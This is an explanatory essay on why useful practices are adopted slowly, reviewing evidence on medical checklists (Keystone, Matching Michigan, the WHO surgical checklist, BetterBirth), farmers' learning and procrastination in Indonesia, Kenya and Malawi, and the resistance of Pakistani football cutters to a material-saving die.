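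Providers may also be less wrong about parents than the experiment suggests. Households in its surveys preferred ORS, but *Treatment of diarrhea in young children* (Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley, 2013) found that 62% of Indian caregivers surveyed in 2012 ranked antibiotics as the strongest medicine, while 23% ranked ORS first. Parents can like ORS and still believe that an antibiotic is more powerful, and a provider who wants to seem effective may respond to that belief. This could help explain why, in the Indian studies cited by *Community-Based Participatory Research and Drug Utilization Research*, about nine in ten parents had heard of ORS, but only 39% of children with diarrhoea got the recommended ORS and zinc, while 72% got antibiotics.

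Gawande saw a similar gap in childbirth when he visited hospitals in northern India. In an average delivery, staff followed about 10 of 29 basic recommended practices, and only 4% of birth attendants washed their hands before examining or delivering a patient. In one unheated delivery room on a near-freezing day, he found a newborn boy wrapped separately from his mother. Holding a baby against the mother's skin keeps it warm, costs nothing and, according to Gawande, cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third.

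The nurse knew this from a class. She had offered it and noted the offer in the record, but the mother felt too cold and refused. The nurse didn't see why Gawande was so concerned, since the baby was asleep and looked fine, but nobody had taken the baby's temperature. A baby who is a few degrees too cold usually looks fine and falls ill only after the family has gone home.

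## Why do checklists work in some hospitals and not in others?

A checklist is a short list that reminds trained people of steps they know how to carry out but sometimes skip. If the team reads it aloud, it also gives junior staff a reason to speak, because a nurse who hesitates to correct a surgeon can still read out the next line.

The idea came to medicine from aviation. On 30 October 1935 Boeing's Model 299, a prototype bomber, took off from an army airfield in Ohio, climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two men. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, was the Army Air Corps' chief of flight testing, and he had forgotten to unlock the elevator and rudder. If someone that experienced could make the mistake, more training was unlikely to prevent it. The army's test pilots instead wrote a list of steps for each stage of a flight, short enough to fit on an index card. According to Gawande,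 who tells the story in *The Checklist* (New Yorker, 2007), they went on to fly the plane 1.8 million miles without an accident. But nobody flew it that far without a list, so we can't know how many crashes the list prevented.

A pilot who skips a step may crash within a minute, but a doctor who skips one may never find out.

### Central-line infections in Michigan

A central line is a narrow tube that doctors insert into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood through it. These infections may kill up to 28,000 patients a year in American intensive care units (ICUs), according to Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. They tested a programme in Michigan, known as Keystone, that promoted five practices for doctors: washing their hands, using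 full sterile coverings, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the groin where possible and removing lines the patient no longer needed.

The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient has a catheter in place) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The median could be zero even if many units still had infections, because a typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. Even at a rate of 1.4, about half of such units would have no infections in a given quarter by chance. A statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals put the overall fall at 66%, which is still very large.

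Keystone had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units that reported data, 48 had no figures from before the programme. The missing figures probably don't explain the result, since the fall was even larger (85%) in the 53 units with continuous data. Later research described in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) also suggests that some of the effect was real. Deaths in hospital fell in 95 Keystone hospitals compared with 364 others in the surrounding region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme reduced infections faster than the existing trend.

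Keystone depended on supplies as well as the simple checklist that popular accounts often credit. When the programme began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine, which doctors use to clean the skin, in their central-line kits. Doctors couldn't use it unless the hospital supplied it, so the programme's leaders wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock it. Six weeks later, 43 hospitals had it in their line-insertion supply carts.

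In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues proposed six mechanisms for the programme's success:

1. **Units joined because others had.** Forty signed up at first, and more followed until the programme covered 85% of Michigan's ICU beds.
2. **Staff formed a community.** They took part in weekly calls at the start, then monthly calls and a residential workshop every six months. They could learn from other hospitals, and they didn't want to fall behind them.
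3. **Staff came to see the infections as preventable.** Workshop speakers told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed how much infection rates differed between units.
4. **New routines changed people's roles.** A nurse watched each insertion with the checklist in hand and could stop the doctor.
5. **Infection figures put pressure on units.** Each unit could compare its own rate with anonymous figures from the others, and many put their results up on noticeboards.
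6. **The leaders could be tough.** If a unit sent no data, they contacted its hospital's chief executive and, if that failed, asked the unit to withdraw. They also told nurses to call them if a doctor refused to follow the list. No nurse called, but some got their way by threatening to.

This account is plausible, but two of the people who wrote it had led the programme, and nobody had studied the units from the inside while the programme was running. They can't say which of the six mattered most, or whether Keystone would have worked with only three of them.

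### England tries to match Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version, called Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. More than 200 ICUs joined, in groups that started at different times. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *'Matching Michigan'* that the rate in adult units fell 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups 20 months later, which was almost the same as Michigan's rate.

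But the staggered start showed that units still waiting to join had improved just as fast, which the Michigan study could not have detected. Each new group entered the programme with about the same infection rate that the previous group had already reached. Infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme didn't target them. Infection rates also didn't fall any faster after staff had their training. Most of the improvement therefore looks like a secular trend, meaning change that was already under way and would have happened without the programme.

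This makes the Michigan result harder to interpret. Infections fell by an estimated 66% under Keystone and by 60% in England over roughly the same length of time, so a background trend can be nearly as large as the fall in Michigan. Keystone may still have contributed to that fall, since English hospitals had been under government pressure to control infections for years, and some of the waiting units may have improved early because they knew their turn was coming.

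Infection figures are also less reliable than they look. Bion and colleagues found that units varied widely in how often they tested patients' blood, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections.

While the programme was running, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English ICUs, 17 of them taking part. They classified the participating units by how much staff credited the programme with changing their work. It had transformed one unit and boosted existing efforts in five, but it changed little in the other 11.

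The programme had less to offer in England than in Michigan. The practices had been official policy since 2007, and one senior doctor thought the only real difference was having to wear a hat. Someone in another unit crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". English staff also had little contact with other units. They attended two short training events, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because so few people joined. Many saw the programme as another government order, and some suspected that officials would use their infection figures to shame them.

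Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were supposed to use the checklist while inserting the line, and only two units did so consistently. Yet handwashing was consistently good and staff routinely cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, even in the two units outside the programme. A unit can therefore follow the practices that prevent infections without using the checklist.

In the transformed unit, earlier attempts to improve had failed, and staff were shocked by how high their infection rate was. A young consultant (a senior doctor) built a team of doctors and nurses. At first only senior nurses watched the insertions, because they would be more confident interrupting. The consultants had nurses watch their own insertions too. Staff reported that infections fell to zero, though the researchers couldn't verify the figures.

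High rates didn't have this effect everywhere, and some units dismissed them as bad data. In one hospital, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only gloves for protection, because the consultant did it that way and would make the rest of the day miserable for anyone who objected. A checklist can't give a nurse or junior doctor the authority to stop an insertion if senior doctors won't accept it.

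### The surgical checklist

The WHO introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The team goes through the 19 items in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are direct checks, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, and others prompt the team to talk.

Haynes and colleagues published the results of the WHO's pilot in 2009. The pilot compared about 3,700 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with almost 4,000 treated afterwards. Many evaluations followed, and the table shows five of them alongside the pilot.

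| Where | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%* | 3.86% to 3.82%* |
| Auckland, one hospital | Before and after | 4% to 3%* | Not given |
| Scotland, national records | Trend from 2000 to 2014 | 0.76% to 0.46% | Not given |
| India, one hospital | Patients randomised | 10% without, 5.7% with | 52% without, 46% with* |
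| Norway, two hospitals | Order of introduction randomised | 1.6% without, 1.0% with* | 19.9% without, 11.5% with |

*Could be due to chance.

The pilot's averages combine very different results from its eight hospitals. In *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* (2016), de Jager, McKenna and colleagues point out that results improved significantly at only three of them, in Jordan, the Philippines and England. At the Philippine hospital, surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%. But the hospitals averaged fewer than 500 patients each in each half of the study, so the other five may have improved too little to detect.

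After Ontario required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) were able to study their effect on a much larger scale than the pilot. They compared more than 215,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. If the checklist had halved deaths, as in the pilot, the death rate would have dropped to about 0.36%, and a study this large would easily have detected that. Instead, there was about one death fewer in every 1,700 operations, which may have been due to chance. The study could not rule out a smaller benefit, however, and a reduction of that size, if real, would be well worth a few minutes of a team's time.

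Complications and other problems fell significantly at six Ontario hospitals, rose significantly at three and didn't change significantly at 92. These results are little evidence that the checklist worked in some of the hospitals and failed in others. Even if it had no effect anywhere, a standard significance test applied to 101 hospitals would produce, on average, about five significant results, split between better and worse, and nine is not far above that.

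Scotland's result is more encouraging. Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. The death rate had been almost flat beforehand and fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the fall. However, hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, and the study can't separate its effect from those of other changes in surgery at the time.

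In Auckland, patients treated after the surgical checklist was introduced spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital during the 90 days after surgery. This gain might have happened without the checklist. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* that surgical results there improved from 2004 to 2013, including the years before the checklist.

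### The randomised evidence

The two randomised trials of surgical checklists both have serious weaknesses, so they don't settle the matter. The Indian trial randomised 700 patients in one hospital to surgery with or without the checklist. If the groups were equal in size, about 35 patients died without the checklist and 20 with it, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 30. The staff knew which patients were in which group. They may also have carried habits from checklist operations into the others, which would make the checklist look less useful than it was. Oddly, deaths were 43% lower with the checklist, but the overall complication rate was almost the same.

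In the Norwegian trial, five surgical specialties introduced the checklist one after another in random order. The advantage of this stepped wedge design is that every department eventually gets the checklist. But operations with the checklist tend to come later than those without it, so researchers have to separate its effect from any background trend. The two groups also had different mixes of surgical procedures.

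De Jager and colleagues also object that the Norwegian researchers left out the 25.6% of operations in which teams should have used the checklist but didn't comply. If those patients were sicker, leaving them out would make the checklist look more effective than it was. This is a fair complaint, but it probably can't account for the whole result. If the missing patients had complications at the original rate of 19.9%, the rate for everyone due to get the checklist would still be only 13.7%. To cancel out the improvement completely, about 44% of the missing patients would have needed to have complications.

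The largest randomised test of a medical checklist was the BetterBirth trial, which studied childbirth in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Semrau and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*, randomly assigned half of 120 health facilities to receive a checklist and eight months of coaching. The trial included more than 157,000 mothers and their babies.

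Independent observers watched a sample of the births. After two months, attendants with the checklist and coaching carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in the other facilities. After 12 months, when the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. The share of births that ended in a death or a serious complication for the mother was almost identical, at 15.1% with the programme and 15.3% without it. The trial found no sign of a reduction, though it could not rule out one of up to 17%.

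So staff can use a checklist, improve their practice and still not save lives. Perhaps attendants needed to carry out nearly all the steps, and 62% was too few. Or perhaps preventing the deaths required skills and staff that a checklist can't supply. It can remind an attendant to have a mask ready for a baby who isn't breathing, but it doesn't teach her to use the mask well or provide a surgeon for an emergency caesarean.

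### What teams record and what they do

BetterBirth had observers, but many hospitals judge their checklist use by their own records. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared a Copenhagen hospital's checklist records with video of 45 gynaecological operations there. A nurse was responsible for ticking off the 28-item list on a computer.

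| Stage | Items recorded as done | Items observed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

Teams always did at least part of the first two stages, but they skipped the last stage in nine operations. The pause before the first cut typically took about 42 seconds for eight items. On average, 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part.

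The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. A nurse's silent check of a patient's wristband didn't count, so patients may have been safer than the 47% suggests. But everyone had agreed to be filmed, and people who know they are on camera may be more careful than usual. The study covered a single operating room, so the gap could be much smaller at other hospitals.

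Even so, the study is a good reason to distrust completed forms. At a hospital in Split, Croatia, the share of checklist items that staff filled in rose from 78% to 95% after a letter from the director, meetings with department heads and an audit. Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, treat this as better compliance, but they examined only the paperwork. Staff may have started to use the checklist properly, or they may have filled in more items because they learned that managers were reading the forms.

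### Poor use, background trends or teamwork?

One explanation for the mixed results is that checklists work when teams use them properly, and many teams don't. Fidelity means how closely people carry out a practice as designed. In a British study of 6,714 patients that de Jager and colleagues include, 11.2% had complications when the team completed the checklist and 16.9% when it didn't. But teams are probably more likely to skip a checklist in a difficult emergency, when complications are more common anyway. BetterBirth is also evidence against this explanation, because it improved fidelity a great deal and patients did no better.

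Background trends can explain the results of many of the before-and-after studies, but not those of the Indian surgical trial, in which surgeons operated on patients with and without the checklist during the same period. Publication bias may also inflate the apparent benefit, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an improvement. De Jager and colleagues add that only about half of surgical complications are thought to be preventable. Several studies reported reductions of more than 60%, which is more than even a perfect checklist should achieve.

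A third possibility is that a checklist works only when the team also learns to communicate better. In an American study by Bliss and colleagues, the complication rate was 23.6% in past operations, 15.9% after three sessions of team training, and 8.2% when trained teams also used the checklist. Training and the checklist each appear to account for half of the improvement. But teams used the checklist in only 73 operations, and about six of those patients had complications. The true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%, a range that includes the 15.9% rate after training alone, so the checklist may have added no benefit.

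Other studies provide less support for the benefits of teamwork. When one British hospital group received a day of training and six weeks of coaching to improve its use of the checklist, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8%, while they fell slightly in a comparison group. The study was small and didn't adjust for differences between patients, so it doesn't prove that training is harmful.

A British lung cancer project tested something like Keystone's community without the checklist. Aveling, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, describe how 30 hospital teams visited one another, attended workshops and made their own improvement plans. Most measures of care improved about as much in hospitals randomly assigned to a control group. The exception was the share of patients who received active treatment, which rose by 5.2% in the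 project and 1.2% in the control group. The teams worked on different problems, so unlike Keystone's nurses, they had no single set of steps that everyone could insist on.

None of these explanations accounts for the most consistent pattern in surgery, which is that poorer countries benefited more. De Jager and colleagues found a significant fall in complications in five of six studies from developing countries, but in only five of 14 from developed ones. For deaths, the figures were three of four and none of 13. (Their count uses unadjusted death rates. One Dutch hospital did see significantly lower mortality after researchers adjusted for differences between patients.)

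The simplest reason is that some hospitals had more to gain. Suppose 3% of surgical patients get an infection if they receive antibiotics on time and 6% if they don't. One hospital gives antibiotics on time to half of its patients, and another to 90%. Both then adopt a checklist, use it equally well, and reach 95%. Infections fall from 4.5% to 3.15% at the first hospital, a reduction of 30%, but only from 3.3% to 3.15% at the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the first hospital, researchers would need about 3,200 patients before the change and 3,200 after. At the second, they would need about 220,000 in each period, for a total roughly twice that of the whole Ontario study.

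## How do individual beliefs and habits delay adoption?

A checklist can only remind people of steps somebody already knows are important. But people can repeat a task for decades without noticing which steps matter. Economists have studied this and other individual causes of delay mostly among farmers, who usually decide for themselves what to plant, keep the gains and see the results within months.

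### Failing to notice

Families in Nusa Penida, Indonesia, have farmed seaweed since the early 1980s. A farmer cuts seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, ties them to lines in shallow water and harvests them 35 to 40 days later. In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had been growing seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could give the distance between their lines and the best distance between pods, but 86% couldn't say how big their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size.

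Hanna and colleagues argue that this kind of inattention sustains itself. A farmer who doubts that pod size matters doesn't keep track of it. He cuts pods of many sizes, which amounts to running an experiment every season, but he can't connect size with yield because he doesn't know which pods were which size. So he never learns otherwise, however long he farms. The loss can be large even if keeping track would take almost no effort.

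To test this, the researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. On 65 plots, the farmers cut their pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large and planted each group on separate lines. If seaweed prices stayed the same, the median farmer could expect to earn about 7% more by using only his best group. On the other 52 plots, the researchers tried a wider range of sizes, and the predicted gain was 38% under the same assumption. They also tested the distance between pods on those 52 plots. The better distance was 15 cm for 80% of farmers, and most of them already used it, which suggests they had learned well about the things they paid attention to.

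The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, but afterwards their pod sizes did not change significantly compared with a control group's. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of his own results and pointed out his best size. Two months later, pods in the trial group were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group, whose pods averaged 95 grams. This change is small and could be due to chance, but the researchers had advised some farmers to use bigger pods and others to use smaller ones, so some larger changes partly cancelled out in the average. The difference between the trial group's response before and after receiving the table was clearer (p = 0.003).

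Every farmer in the trial got the table, and staff talked each of them through it, so the study can't separate the effect of the table from that of personal advice or extra time to think. But only about 10% of these farmers had said they would change their methods because an official, a charity or a friend recommended it, while about 40% had said they would after seeing results from other plots.

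### Putting it off

Farmers in western Kenya knew about fertiliser, and most thought it worked. Of those who had taken part in a demonstration on their own land, 98% said they would use it the next season, but only 36% did. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011), in *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, suspected procrastination. A farmer has money just after the harvest but doesn't need fertiliser for months. Buying it means a trip to town, so she puts it off, confident she will still have the money later, but she has spent it by the time she needs the fertiliser.

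If so, a small convenience at the right moment should help more than its value suggests. The researchers had field officers visit farmers just after the harvest and offer them fertiliser at full price with free delivery. Farmers had to decide on the spot and could pay in cash or maize. Free delivery saved them a half-hour round trip on foot, worth less than 5% of what buyers typically spent. In the first season, 45% of farmers offered this used fertiliser, compared with 34% of those who weren't. In the second season, the researchers also varied the timing and the price.

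| Offer, with free delivery | Timing | Bought from the officer | Increase in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | Just after harvest | 39% | 16.5 points |
| Full price | Farmer chose the time before harvest | 41% | 20.7 points |
| Full price | Two to four months after harvest | 20% | 9.6 points* |
| Half price | Two to four months after harvest | 46% | 14.2 points |

*Could be due to chance. Increases allow for earlier differences between the groups.

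Free delivery just after the harvest therefore did about as much as a 50% discount later. The comparison somewhat favours the early offer, because many farmers had already planted by the later visits and could only fertilise growing plants. A smaller pilot gives stronger evidence that farmers often don't carry out their plans to buy. When farmers had to pay at once, 64% bought fertiliser. When the officer came back for the money a few days later, 70% ordered it but only 30% paid. When he came back after a few months, 61% ordered it and 17% paid.

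This pattern doesn't prove that farmers were impatient, since a family may spend its savings on a sick child. But many farmers seem to have expected trouble keeping the money. When they could choose the timing in advance, 44% asked the officer to come right after the harvest, although waiting would have let them keep their cash for longer. Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation, because when officers reminded farmers after the harvest in a later season to buy early, the reminders had no significant effect.

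Duflo and colleagues may have overstated what the farmers were giving up. Half a teaspoon of fertiliser per plant cost about $20 an acre and added maize worth about $25. After the cost of extra labour, the return was 15 to 23% over a season, or 52 to 85% a year. Duflo and colleagues put the typical farmer's gain at $10 to $16 a season by applying the yearly rate to one season's spending. The seasonal rate gives only $3 to $4. On the $1.92 that buyers typically spent, the profit would be about 30 to 45 cents, compared with about 8 cents in wages lost during the walk to buy it. Fertiliser would still be a good investment, but it is less puzzling that farmers didn't buy it.

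The programme's effect was also temporary, with fertiliser use falling back to the comparison group's level in the seasons after each offer. The visits had helped farmers overcome delay for one season but had not changed their habits.

### Learning from others

A farmer may also delay trying a new seed because he bears the cost, while his neighbours learn from the result for free. Suppose a first attempt costs him $10 in lost harvest, he learns something worth $6, and each of nine neighbours learns something worth $2. The village gains $14 overall, but he loses $4, so he waits for someone else to go first. Nobody plants the seed if every farmer reasons this way.

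*Learning by Doing and Learning from Others* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1995) used survey data that followed rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were spreading. It found evidence that not knowing how to manage the new seeds was a significant barrier to adoption, and that this barrier shrank as farmers gained experience. It also found that farmers did not fully take into account how their own learning would benefit the rest of the village.

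Foster and Rosenzweig's study was not an experiment, and learning is hard to identify in survey data. Olken explains in *Technology Lecture 1* that neighbours may change their methods together because something unobserved, such as good rain, affects them all. Foster and Rosenzweig dealt with this by using the order of events over several years, which helps but is weaker than randomly choosing who learns first.

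*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in 200 villages in Malawi. Government advisers taught two farmers in each village to plant maize in shallow pits, which hold water around the plant. Almost nobody there used the method, which takes a lot of digging at first but raised the trained farmers' yields by an estimated 44%.

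In a quarter of the villages, the advisers chose two farmers as they normally would. In another quarter, the researchers picked two well-connected farmers, and 18% of households knew both. In a third group, they picked one well-connected farmer and one who was usually less central to village life, and only 6% of households knew both. In the remaining villages, they chose farmers by where they lived. Picking two farmers with few shared contacts makes sense if people need to hear from only one, but if people need to hear from two, the farmers should share as many contacts as possible.

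By the third year, at least one other surveyed farmer had adopted pits in 85% of the villages with two well-connected teachers, 73% of those with one, and 54% of those where the advisers had chosen the teachers. The difference between 85% and 73% could be due to chance. The share of farmers using pits was still low everywhere. It was about 11% in the villages with two well-connected teachers and 7.5% where the advisers had chosen, a difference that could also be due to chance.

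Beaman and colleagues also compared individual farmers who had similar contacts but differed in how many of those contacts had been trained. In the second year, knowing two trained farmers raised the chance of having heard of pit planting by 12 percentage points, while knowing one raised it by only 3. The increases in actual use were 3.9 and 1.2 points, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.16). So people seem to learn more from two contacts than from one, but the study did not show that they need to hear from two before they act.

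More information might not have been enough. Only 30% of the trained farmers used pits in the first year, even though they knew how and would receive a gift worth $8 if they did. The researchers think that a village with no adopters after three years will probably never have many. That seems too pessimistic, because the survey covered only some households in each village, and adoption that follows an S-curve starts slowly.

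Neighbours may influence adoption for longer than official advisers do. *Innovation and diffusion of crops, inputs and techniques*, which draws on a 15-year survey, reports that by 2009 advisers had much less influence than before on whether farmers adopted seed and fertiliser, while neighbours had about the same influence.

### Explanations with less proof

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people imaginary choices, such as how to invest an inheritance, and found that they chose an option more often when it was described as the existing arrangement. They also found that when Harvard University offered its staff new health insurance plans, new employees chose them much more often than existing employees did. But switching might have meant changing doctors, so some existing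 employees had a good reason to keep their old plans.

People also tend to blame someone more for causing harm by acting than by not acting, which is called omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a disease that killed 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevented it but could itself kill. Many said they would refuse the vaccine even when it was clearly less dangerous than the disease. These were answers to a questionnaire, and parents may behave differently at a clinic.

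Doctors' real decisions provide some evidence of omission bias. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied doctors in Ontario. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with this irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous bleeding. After a patient on warfarin had a serious bleed, the doctor's odds of prescribing it to later patients fell by about a fifth, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. When a patient who was not on warfarin had a stroke, prescribing didn't change significantly. Omission bias predicts this pattern, but a bleed is also easier to trace to the drug than a stroke is to its absence, so doctors may simply have noticed the harm from prescribing more than the harm from not prescribing.

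Professional pride is harder to test because researchers can't easily vary it in an experiment. The senior doctors in England who resisted the central-line checklist may have felt that it insulted their skill. They may also have been used to their own routine or doubted that their patients were getting infections, and an observer would see the same resistance in each case.

The "Semmelweis reflex" is a supposed tendency to reject new evidence automatically because it contradicts established beliefs. Many doctors took up chlorine washing while rejecting Semmelweis's theory, so the story behind the name is largely wrong. The laboratory evidence is better. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students made-up studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, and supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing.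 But the students had nothing to gain from being right. Surgeons adopted ether within months although it contradicted what they believed, so any such reflex is weak when the benefit is obvious. Demanding more proof of a surprising claim can also be reasonable, so to demonstrate the reflex in practice, researchers would need to show that professionals reject evidence more firmly than its quality deserves.

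### Use that fades

A person who overcomes all these obstacles and adopts a practice may still stop using it. Duke University Hospital had a computer tool that used patients' records to predict who was likely to return unexpectedly after going home. Staff could arrange more follow-up care for those patients or delay their discharge. According to Fuqua School of Business' *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work*, use of the tool rose and then declined. Researchers held workshops with clinicians, case managers and other staff to find out why.

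The US government fines hospitals with too many readmissions, and this pressure led to training and early use of the tool. As readmissions became a less urgent problem, managers turned to other matters. Success could therefore lead to less training, leaving new staff less familiar with the tool. The Covid-19 pandemic also seems to have drawn attention away from it.

Staff also struggled to see whether the tool helped. Suppose it cut readmissions among high-risk patients from 20% to 18%. A case manager with 200 such patients a year would see about 36 return instead of 40, but the number would vary by five or six from year to year anyway. She could use the tool for years without being able to tell whether it worked.

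The Duke researchers turned the staff's explanations into a mathematical model. It can show that these causes could produce a rise and fall, but not how much each one contributed at the hospital. The BetterBirth trial in India measured fading directly. Birth attendants lost some of their improvement after the coaching ended but kept much of it, whereas the Kenyan farmers lost all of theirs.

### From farmers to professionals

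Of the three causes that researchers tested on farmers, failure to notice seems the most likely to apply to trained professionals. The seaweed farmers failed to notice despite their experience, and a surgeon whose patient develops an infection days after an operation gets much less useful feedback than they did. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this is why surgeons long overlooked the importance of a sterile operating room, and that experienced teachers and textile managers have missed good practices too. These are interpretations of past cases, which the seaweed trial didn't test.

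Showing health professionals figures on their own practice, known as audit and feedback, does change what they do, but usually only slightly. *Audit and feedback* (2012), a review of 140 randomised trials by Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues, found that the share of care that followed recommendations typically rose by about 4 percentage points.

The fertiliser results probably apply less well to professionals. A Kenyan farmer had to keep money safe for months, while a doctor can prescribe a different drug at the next appointment. Procrastination may still matter when a new method takes effort at the start, such as learning unfamiliar software. Asking people to commit before they get busy might then help. Professionals also have journals and guidelines, so they depend less on neighbours for basic information, though they may still want to see a colleague use a method before trying it themselves.

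The biggest difference between the farmers and the doctors may be how freely they can act on what they learn. A seaweed farmer who sees that larger pods grow better can cut larger ones for his next crop and keep the extra income. Many doctors in Michigan couldn't use chlorhexidine, whatever they knew about it, until their hospitals stocked it.

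## How do organisations delay adoption?

In an organisation, one person often decides on a new method and another has to use it, while a third may get the benefit. A method that is good for the organisation as a whole can therefore fail because someone who loses by it obstructs it.

### The football makers' die

Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year, roughly 40% of the world's output. Most of these balls have 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which workers called cutters stamp from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Unlike hexagons, pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24% of a sheet when cutting them. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe how one of the team saw a better arrangement in a video of a Chinese factory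 and, with his wife, an architect, designed a die to match. The new die increased the number of pentagons cutters got from a sheet from about 250 to about 272.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, with a half-hour demonstration. They gave another 18 firms $300 in cash, the value of the die, and gave 79 firms nothing. They expected the first group to start using the die quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it, as had one large firm that had bought its own dies.

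The costs of a cheap promotional ball show that the owners stood to gain. Getting 272 pentagons instead of 250 from the same amount of material reduces the material in each one by 8.1%. The researchers cautiously assumed that cutting the pentagons would take 50% longer.

| Cost per ball | Rupees |
|---|---|
| Total | 211 |
| Sheet material (46% of the total) | 97 |
| Material for pentagons (a third of that) | 32 |
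| **Material saved by the new die (8.1%)** | **2.6** |
| Cutter's pay (at most 1% of the total) | 2.1 |
| Pay for cutting pentagons (a third of that) | 0.7 |
| **Extra pay if pentagons take 50% longer** | **0.35** |

An owner who paid the cutter in full for the extra time would still save about 2.25 rupees a ball, or 1.1% of the cost. That is worthwhile in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The researchers estimate that the median firm would save $493 a month and recover its starting costs in 37 days, or in 19 days if it got the die free.

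But more than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece, and a cutter on piece rates gets nothing for saving material. If a third of his work takes 50% longer, the whole job takes about 17% longer, so he earns 14% less for the same hours. On a monthly income of about $150, that is a loss of $21. The loss may have been smaller in practice, because cutters in later tests took only 27% longer per sheet and got more pentagons from it. At that speed, a cutter would lose about $13 a month if the firm paid him by the sheet, or $8 if it paid him by the panel. He would also be slowest at first, while he learned to use the new die.

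The cutters could resist the die by telling the owner that it wasn't much good, whereas French gunsmiths had fought Blanc's musket locks openly. In one factory, a cutter privately told the survey team that he could get 10 to 12 extra pieces from a sheet. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner immediately had him cut a sheet, and he produced 275 pieces in 2 minutes 25 seconds. The firm later adopted the die.

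Atkin and colleagues explain why owners believed their cutters with a model in which the cutter's advice usually leads to the right choice. Suppose that out of ten new tools, five are useless, four speed up the work, and one saves material but slows the work down. Owner and cutter agree about the first nine, so an owner who always takes the cutter's advice makes the right choice nine times. If he rejected every tool, he would be right only five times. So a sensible owner may keep listening even though the cutter will mislead him about the tenth tool. The last big change in cutting at Sialkot had been a die that saved labour, which gave owners little reason to expect a die that needed more of it.

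In September 2013 the researchers tested this explanation on the 31 firms from the first group that were still making balls. They reminded all 31 about the die and offered 15 of them a bonus of $150 for one cutter and $120 for one printer, about a month's income, if the two men could show they could use it. Printers had to adjust their screens to the new pattern. Among firms that hadn't yet adopted the die, five of the 13 with the offer adopted it within a few months, compared with none of the 13 without the offer. NBER's *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology* (2015) reports that after a year only one firm without the offer had adopted it.

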